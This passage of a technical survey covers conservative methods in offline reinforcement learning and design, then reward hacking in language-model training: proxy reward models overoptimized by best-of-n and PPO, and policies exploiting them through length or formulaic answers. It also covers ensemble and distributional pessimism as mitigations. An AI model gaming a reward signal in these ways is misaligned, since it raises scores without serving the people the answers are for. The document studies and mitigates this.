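In laboratory tests, the designs were more specific than 72% of the original sequences in the Jurkat cell line and 80% in the K562 cell line. The best K562 promoter was 76% more specific than the best one in the fine-tuning data. This shows that the whole procedure can find better designs than its data contain. It doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because the candidates also came from a model with $\alpha = 0$, and the pretraining and the selection step may have helped as much.

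Model-based design has also worked without COMs. *Model-driven generation of artificial yeast promoters* (2020) reports highly active promoters from random screening, simulated evolution and gradient ascent, some versions of which included a penalty for extrapolation. *Automated model-predictive design of synthetic promoters to control transcriptional profiles in bacteria* (2022) describes 35 designed promoters built and measured in *E. coli*. The predictions matched the measurements with an $R^2$ of 0.80, although the promoters shared only about 27% of their sequence. The researchers aimed for specified activity levels, from low to high, rather than the maximum. A search for a mid-range target is less likely to select extreme errors, so the accuracy of its predictions is a poor guide to what happens when a search maximizes the prediction.

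Laboratory results can also be wrong. Ma and Zhao describe the largest machine learning campaign in materials science, which screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability. An automated laboratory then used the rankings and reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known.

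## Choosing how conservative to be without new experiments

Every conservative method has a setting for how conservative it is, such as CQL's penalty weight or MOReL's disagreement threshold. Reddy and colleagues could use laboratory tests of their promoters to make part of that choice, but someone who can't run tests has to choose using only the recorded data. If the penalty is too weak, the optimizer exploits the model's errors, and if it is too strong, the policy copies the data without improving on it.

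The predicted return can't settle the choice. Many methods pick the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $\hat J(\pi) - \alpha D(\pi)$, where $\hat J$ is the return that the learned objective predicts and $D$ measures the distance from the data. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy under a weight $\alpha_1$, and $\pi_2$ the best under a larger weight $\alpha_2$. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

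$$\hat J(\pi_1) - \alpha_1 D(\pi_1) \ge \hat J(\pi_2) - \alpha_1 D(\pi_2), \qquad \hat J(\pi_2) - \alpha_2 D(\pi_2) \ge \hat J(\pi_1) - \alpha_2 D(\pi_1)$$

Adding the inequalities gives $D(\pi_1) \ge D(\pi_2)$, and the left one then gives $\hat J(\pi_1) \ge \hat J(\pi_2)$. A weaker penalty therefore never lowers the predicted return. A user who picks the setting with the highest predicted return will choose the weakest penalty available, whatever the true returns are.

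### Ranking policies from the records

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) proposed training policies with many settings, scoring each one from the data, and running only the few with the highest scores. To see which scoring method works, they trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks and measured every policy's true value over 100 episodes.

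The score that worked best came from *fitted Q evaluation*. It discards the critic that trained the policy, holds the policy fixed, and trains a new critic on the same records. The method is fitted Q-iteration with the candidate policy's own choice in place of the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

The policy's score is the new critic's average value estimate at the starting states. A new critic helps because the policy was optimized against the old one, so it favors actions that the old critic overestimates. The new critic has different random errors, and the policy wasn't optimized against them. But both critics are trained on the same records, so they can share errors about actions missing from those records.

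The comparison included policies that copied the data, policies trained by weighted copying similar to IQL's (CRR), and policies that followed the critic with no restraint (D4PG). The critics from training overestimated the true value on every task. On the simulated humanoid tasks, they gave D4PG's policies the highest scores, although those policies were the worst. Fitted Q evaluation reduced the overestimates on every task. For the copying and CRR policies, the rank correlation between its scores and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 means the same order. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation stayed low.

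| Score computed from the data | How well it ranked policies |
|---|---|
| Starting-state value, new critic | Best overall |
| Starting-state value, critic from training | Worse, especially where it overestimates most |
| Average value over all recorded states | Slightly worse than the starting-state value |
| How much higher the critic rates actions from successful trajectories | Worse on nearly all tasks |
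| Bellman error | Poorly |

The Bellman error is a poor criterion for ranking because it measures whether the critic's values match its own targets. A critic can match its targets exactly while every value is 10 too high, as in the earlier calculation.

Fitted Q evaluation is therefore useful for comparing policies that stay near the data. It can help choose between two fairly strong penalties, but it is unreliable for finding where a penalty becomes too weak. In the clinic, scoring a policy that operates on improving patients requires estimating the value of an operation no doctor performed, and a new network's estimate is also unsupported by the data. Paine and colleagues also counted a selection as good if the best of its top five policies was nearly the best overall, but finding out which of the five is best requires real trials.

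Importance weighting has the same limitation for a different reason, which is that fewer histories remain usable as the new policy departs from the behaviour policy at more steps. In the earlier example, where the behaviour policy tosses a coin at each of 20 steps, a new policy that departs from the coin at one step can still use 5,000 of 10,000 histories, but one that departs at ten steps can use only about ten. Paine and colleagues left importance weighting out of their comparison because the ratios are hard to compute for continuous actions.

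Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as the network size and learning rate. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that choosing these settings may be no easier than the original problem, and derives four ways to do it with guarantees. Paine and colleagues varied only the length of training, which made little difference, although the estimates for D4PG eventually diverged on one task. A sensible precaution is to run the evaluation with several settings and trust only the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

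The evidence for fitted Q evaluation is otherwise fairly good. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Voloshin and colleagues' comparison of 33 ways to evaluate a policy from data, in which fitted Q evaluation did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Applications don't always use it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies Paine's workflow to deciding how long to hold buses at stops, using records of buses that ran without such control. It ranks policies by the average value from the critic that trained them, and that kind of critic overestimated on every one of Paine's tasks.

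### Tuning on the real environment

Published scores give little guidance on how conservative to be, because researchers usually choose the strength by running policies in the simulator. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many papers present a method as purely offline but report its performance after extensive tuning in the simulator, often without stating how many runs it took. They also found that earlier model-based methods took the rule for ending an episode directly from the target environment, so the planner used the exact condition that counts as a robot falling.

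Their own protocol gives each method a stated budget of test episodes, draws eight trained policies at random, spends the budget testing them, and reports the true return of the one with the best test results. Each test yields the return of one episode, as it would in a real deployment. Small budgets make the choice unreliable. If eight policies are equally good, single returns vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each policy gets ten episodes, the policy with the best test results appears about 0.22 better than it is.

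*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that plain copying is often better when the budget is small. This is probably because copying has no penalty to set, so a user is less likely to get a very bad policy by picking the wrong value.

The largest study of tuning so far is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026). It covers 162,864 policies, ten algorithms and 114 datasets, half of them from continuous control tasks and half from Atari games, and took nearly a million GPU-hours. No algorithm was best everywhere, and the leader depended on where the data came from:

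| Source of the data | Algorithm with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions |
| Planners combined with trained policies | ACT |
| Policies trained to copy other data | Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | IQL |
| Scripted controllers | BCQ |
| Atari games, one expert policy per game | BCP, which copies only the better trajectories |

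ACT also had the best overall score on continuous control. ACT and BCP are imitation methods with no penalty on values, so imitation led in both halves of the study. This fits the earlier advice to try imitation first when the data come from one competent policy, as they did in all the Atari datasets and many of the others.

With published settings, BCQ beat IQL across 49 datasets, but after tuning IQL came out ahead. Most of the gain in score came within 25 to 50 trials per dataset, though on continuous control the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. The ranking also depended on which datasets were used. When Omi and colleagues drew ten continuous-control datasets at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about a quarter of the time. Tuned CQL scored near zero on a medium ant maze, where the 2020 paper had reported 61 out of 100. The two datasets are not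 identical, but the original CQL code gave results similar to the tuned version's when rerun on the new data, so a programming error is unlikely.

On continuous control, CQL's and ReBRAC's scores were most strongly associated with the settings that determine how conservative each method is. For CQL this was the threshold that controls its penalty, and for ReBRAC it was the weight on staying near the recorded actions. For CQL on Atari, however, the learning rate mattered far more than the penalty weight.

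All this tuning used scores from the real environment. Omi and colleagues ran every trained policy for 100 episodes in the simulator it was meant for, and part of the search used those scores to decide which settings to try next. With about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, that is 20,000 test episodes per pair, while an offline user has none. The tuned scores therefore indicate what each algorithm can do with good settings, but they are weak evidence of which algorithm would do best for a user who has to guess.

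One part of the study does apply to such a user. For each algorithm, Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of the combinations of settings from other environments, then used the median of each setting on 25 held-out environments. The average score, ignoring the top and bottom quarters, rose from 0.47 with the software library's defaults to 0.70, compared with 0.93 after full tuning. The borrowed settings thus gave half the benefit of full tuning without any tests on the target environments. All the environments were simulated robots and mazes from the same collections, so a hospital should expect less benefit from this method.

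A score of 1 on this scale means the average return in the dataset, so even the fully tuned policies were slightly below the data on the usual measure. On the 28 datasets of simulated walking, balancing and reaching tasks, most algorithms were within a few percent of 1. On many of these datasets, even the best penalty would have improved little on copying the data.

### Good scores from the wrong rewards

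A method may score well on a benchmark without having optimized the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, two strongly pessimistic algorithms still learned good policies. Some outperformed the policy that collected the data, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

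This happens because an episode stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens after a fall. A pessimistic method gives a low value to anything that leads out of the data, so it learns to avoid falling whatever the rewards are. In Hopper, staying upright longer usually means travelling further, so the policy earns a high true score.

Suppose reversed rewards give the robot −0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth −50. If the unknown state after a fall is worth zero, falling after three steps is worth about −1.5, so falling is the better choice. But if the method gives that state the worst possible value, −100 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, falling is worth −98.5 and the robot keeps hopping. The method therefore has to be pessimistic enough and carry the low value back through many steps. Copying doesn't do this, because an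 action that appears in the data can still lead out of the data several steps later.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the recorded reward, which may be wrong, and the cost $c$ is 1 for every state-action pair absent from the data. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the reward hardly matters. Li and colleagues say that data for which this holds have a *positive bias*, and they call the tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

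The effect disappears without such a bias. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a record's length is unrelated to its quality, and in most cases the algorithms trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the data or a policy trained to imitate it. They also did worse with wrong rewards on the Hopper and Walker datasets that mix many policies, because only some of the many ways to stay within such data are good. IQL was less sensitive to wrong rewards than CQL, which failed almost completely with them on Walker.

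High scores on Hopper or Walker may therefore reflect how the data were collected more than the method's ability to maximize a reward. Scores on HalfCheetah are better evidence of that ability. Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as a control. They also propose measuring each dataset's bias by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the lowest return from training on wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three controls gets 75, the bias is 4. If the worst control gets 20, the bias is 1.25, and a good score on that dataset must come mostly from the rewards.

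The bias can also favor the wrong behavior. A hospital record may end because the patient died or recovered and went home. If the records don't mark discharge as a success, a pessimistic method may avoid treatments that cure people quickly. Users can check for this by looking at why records end before they choose a penalty. They can also sometimes use the bias deliberately. When Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety violation from a benchmark of safety tasks, ordinary pessimistic algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized ones, although neither kind did well on tasks that involve moving in a circle.

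### Even and uneven penalties

A penalty's size matters less than whether it changes the ranking of the actions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 1.0 and the next best 0.8. Subtracting 10 from both leaves the policy's choice unchanged, but subtracting 0.3 from only the best action, because the dataset has few records of it, makes the policy choose the wrong one.

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) develops this idea for policies that must work in situations they weren't trained on. Its example is a robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around its target. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested on the rest of the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which action is best, so the correct values are the same in every orientation.

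They prove that if the pessimistic values respect this symmetry, and the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others, the policy is optimal in the new positions with high probability, however pessimistic the values are. They also construct problems where far less pessimistic values that break the symmetry are guaranteed to produce a worse policy. In experiments with the robot arm, symmetric values kept test performance close to the best possible even when the pessimism was ten times the maximum return. With asymmetric values, performance fell as pessimism increased.

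The proofs assume infinitely wide networks trained to reproduce given values, and a policy that is already optimal in the training positions. The theorems therefore concern transfer to new situations and don't address how to get good values. They also separate the penalty's size from its unevenness, which usually change together when someone raises the penalty weight. CQL's penalty depends on how often each action appears in the data, so raising its weight makes the penalty both larger and more uneven.

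When the problem has a known symmetry, it makes sense to correct the unevenness directly. The usual approach adds rotated copies of the records and trains as before. Weltevrede and colleagues instead penalized the final policy for acting differently in rotated versions of the same state, and found that this improved generalization the most for both IQL and CQL on the robot arm.

### Whether more data removes the problem

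If overestimation came only from gaps in the data, caution would matter less as datasets grew. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) suggests that other limits then become more important. Seohong Park and colleagues varied the method for learning values separately from the method for turning values into a policy, called *policy extraction*, and found that the choice of extraction method often mattered more.

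Weighted behavioral cloning, which IQL uses, only shifts probability among recorded actions, so it makes limited use of what the critic has learned. Park and colleagues found that following the critic's gradient while staying close to the data, as TD3+BC does, often worked much better with the same kind of critic. They also found that policies could be accurate on the recorded states and still fail on the new states they reached when deployed.

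Their 2025 paper, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested much larger datasets of up to a billion transitions on difficult simulated tasks. Several standard offline methods stopped improving well below optimal performance. The paper attributes this mainly to the length of the tasks, because bootstrapping errors build up over more steps in longer tasks.

Adding up $n$ recorded rewards before using the critic's estimate shortens the chain. In the earlier example, where overestimates of 0.1 per update added up to 10, ten-step targets cut the total to $0.1/(1-0.99^{10})$, or about 1. But the target then follows the recorded actions for ten steps, so it partly measures the behaviour policy instead of the new one. These multi-step methods greatly improved the results on large datasets. A stronger penalty would lower the estimates but leave just as many steps over which errors can accumulate.

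Many of these tasks come from OGBench, a set of 85 datasets that Park and colleagues designed to test skills such as joining parts of different trajectories and planning over long tasks. It shows a method's limits better than older benchmarks, where copying already does well. Caution is still necessary despite these results, because a billion transitions leave gaps if they all come from one policy, and few people outside simulation have that many.

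### Loosening the penalty as new data arrive

If some new trials become possible, a cautious policy is a safe starting point but a poor way to learn more. In the earlier two-action example, the pessimistic policy chose the well-tested action A over action B, which had a higher average but only 4 trials. If that policy runs for a year, A's lower bound rises from 0.5 toward its average of 0.6, but B still has only 4 trials, so we never learn whether B is better.

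If B's average stayed at 0.8 after eight deliberate trials, its lower bound would reach 0.51 and the policy would switch to B, gaining about 0.2 on every later decision. If B were really worth only 0.3, the eight trials would reduce total reward by 2.4.

Several recent methods try to plan such trials. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy to seek out a chosen, moderate level of uncertainty. If they reward the agent only for reaching that level, it goes there and stops, so they also reward it for moving along the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states. Because the policy doesn't change after deployment, engineers can test its behavior in a simulator beforehand. So far, they have tried the method only on a two-dimensional navigation task with a hand-written uncertainty function.

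The right amount of caution also depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained offline with different levels of caution and then trained further online. The most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic one did best when the rewards and dynamics had changed. Its method keeps a pool of policies and learns during deployment which one to use in each state.

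When interactions are limited, trials spent comparing policies leave fewer for improving one. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats comparison and improvement as a single problem of finding the policy and the amount of further training that give the highest value within a fixed number of interactions. The policy that looks best at the start may not improve the most. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides a limited budget between testing and training, and warns that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment.

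For a user with few trials and costly mistakes, a gradual procedure is more suitable than handing control to the new policy at once:

1. Train policies with several penalty strengths, including plain copying, and rank them with fitted Q evaluation. Start with a cautious one that ranks well under several evaluation settings.
2. Use it for a small, randomly chosen share of cases and keep the current policy for the rest. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and the current policy remains available as a fallback.
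3. Compare the new policy's actual return with both the current policy's return and its own predicted return. If single returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 400 episodes with each policy.
4. If the actual return is at least as high as predicted, loosen the penalty by one step. If it is lower, the model is still overestimating, so keep the penalty or strengthen it.
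5. Set aside a fixed number of trials for actions with high estimates and few records, provided that a bad result would be tolerable.
6. Retrain on the old and new records together, recalculate the penalties, and return to the second step with the new policy.

The size of each step should depend on how much harm a bad policy could do before anyone notices. A website's operators can learn within hours that a new way of recommending articles is worse, but a hospital may need months to see the effect of a treatment rule. By then the rule will have affected every patient assigned to it, so the share of patients in the second step needs to be small.

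## Conservatism against learned reward models in language models

Developers of language models rarely have a formula for a good answer, so they collect human judgments and fit a reward model to them. Usually a person sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices under the *Bradley–Terry model*:

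$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

With a one-point lead, people are expected to pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%.

The language model is the policy, and a whole answer counts as one action. There is no Bellman update, so the problem resembles a design problem more than a sequential decision problem. The language model can generate any number of new answers, but the set of human judgments is fixed, so only the reward model scores the new answers. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises those scores without improving the answers.

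### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

*Best-of-n selection* leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence between this procedure and the starting model depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights instead. Developers commonly use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps, and add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model they started with:

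$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales. If one answer scores two points above another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 7.4 when $\lambda = 1$ and 55 when $\lambda = 0.5$. The penalty does not depend on whether the data support the reward model's score for an answer.

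### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring how the true score changes during optimization would take thousands of human judgments at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

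At first the gold score rose with the proxy score, and later it fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best of 6 answers has a true score of about 0.75, the best of 150 reaches the peak of 1.0, and the best of 22,000 falls back to 0.75.

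Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting model, because its slope approaches infinity there.

One prompt from their experiments was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts are noisier than the averaged curves, but the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so it is also an imperfect measure of answer quality, like the learned oracles in Design-Bench. Gao and colleagues note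 that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would still rise with the proxy, but more slowly, by the same shrinkage factor as in Smith and Winkler's correction.

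Their other results bear on how to spend a budget:

- **Labels:** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.
- **Reward model size:** Larger reward models gave higher true scores and lost them more slowly.
- **Language model size:** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
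- **KL penalty:** The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach its peak, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

They also estimated how much the final true score would improve if developers collected new labels and refit the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points. The formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \ln k$. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.35. They did not test the estimate's assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

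### Pessimistic ensembles

The remedies from offline reinforcement learning are easy to apply to learned reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $w$ of the variance. The table shows three invented answers, with $w = 0.5$.

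| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Y | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

The mean ranks Z highest. The two pessimistic rules both rank Y highest but disagree about the order of X and Z. The minimum ranks X above Z because it uses only each answer's lowest score, while the variance penalty counts a single high score against an answer as much as a single low one.

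Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In half of the tests they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. Under best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule overoptimized, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels.

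Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but removing it also required a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not visibly lower the final score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did lower the score. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, so there seems to be little reason to train more members of this kind.

These numbers come from small models and simulated feedback. The flipped labels were also random, whereas real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident or well-formatted answers.

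### Errors that survive an ensemble

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), the reply from Google researchers, used real human judgments. The team trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

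The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on the first two tasks. Reinforcement learning drove their scores further apart.

Reward models that shared a pretraining run gave more similar scores, including when they were wrong. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both types beat single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models made similar errors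 on these outputs, so combining them did not help.

Eisenstein and colleagues also note that the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so each reward model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. This makes the minimum across models meaningless. They fixed the problem with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Even with this fix, they found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus a standard deviation.

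Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for lighter versions. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several small output layers on one shared network and, unlike Eisenstein and colleagues, favors taking the minimum of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other options, including averaging the weights of several reward models into one, and cites a comparison in which *low-rank adapters* (small trainable additions to a frozen network) worked better than separate output layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that needs no ensemble. If Eisenstein and colleagues are right, sharing a network has a drawback, because the ensemble members also share its errors.

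Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how large that price is. Suppose $J$ judges, which may be reward models or language models that grade answers, each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have an average correlation $\rho$. The error of their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

which is what $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges would give. The expected disagreement is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$:

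| Judges | Correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Disagreement falls as the risk rises. A penalty on disagreement is therefore smallest for the most dependent panel, whose average is the least reliable.

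The earlier limit on the optimizer's curse also applies to a panel of judges. If $v$ is the error variance of the panel's average score and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner of $K$ candidates is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, not counting any error shared by all candidates for the prompt. With 1,000 candidates and an error variance of 1 for each judge, the limit is 3.7 for one judge and 2.9 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more judges at that correlation lowers the limit further, but never below 2.6.

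The judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error, because adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score the same. An outside measure of quality is needed, but its noise cannot be distinguished from a shared error. Afrin and Shihab solve this with two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a judge outside the ensemble. They tested the theory in simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, and in audits of real models from three families. They report that the results support the theory and that disagreement among judges is a limited warning sign under heavier search.

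### Deriving the size of the penalty

Coste and colleagues tuned the variance weight $w$ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it instead. They replace the single score with a *distributional reward model*, which gives a probability distribution $p(r)$ over the reward of each answer. An imagined adversary may then replace $p$ with a worse distribution $q$, but has to pay $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between them. The lowest value the adversary can reach is the pessimistic reward:

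$$\tilde r = \min_q\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\lambda}$, which shifts weight to the low ones. For large $\lambda$ the adversary can change little and the result is the mean. For $\lambda$ near zero it is the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly

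$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

All three of Coste's rules are therefore special cases. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\lambda$ as in the KL penalty on the policy, which makes $w = 1/2\lambda$ and leaves nothing to tune.

The normal approximation can fail badly. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

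| $\lambda$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\lambda = 0.25$ the approximation is far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

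The proposal to share one $\lambda$ also fits poorly with the experiments of Coste and colleagues. Their KL weight of 0.01 would imply a variance weight of 50, but they used 0.5 for best-of-$n$ and 0.1 in one of their PPO comparisons. Hahami and colleagues allow separate weights, but then the user must again tune a setting. Their work is theoretical, with an illustration but no trained policy. They also show that pessimism comes from the imagined adversary and not from uncertainty itself, since a Bayesian reading of the same objective flips the signs in the formula, so uncertainty raises the reward.

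*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) modifies PPO by multiplying the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward. For the same relative increase in probability, an answer with a variance of 4 gets four times the penalty of one with a variance of 1, so the policy changes mostly where the scores are reliable. The paper motivates this with ten reward models that were trained on the same data with the same settings but gave widely different scores to the same answer.

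In a toy problem with three possible answers, ordinary optimization ended up worse than the starting policy in 39% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.15% for the variance-weighted version. In further experiments, 80 policies were trained with each method for several pairings of a language model (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B or Mistral-7B) with a source of rewards, and the true rewards of the variance-weighted policies varied less. In the Qwen and Mistral tests, a large language model gave a range of scores for each text. The training reward was a random point in that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The errors were therefore independent by design, so those tests could not detect the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

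### Pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, so each policy implies a reward, $r = \lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

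$$-\ln\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

DPO and related methods still optimize a learned objective, which is implicit in the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimization.

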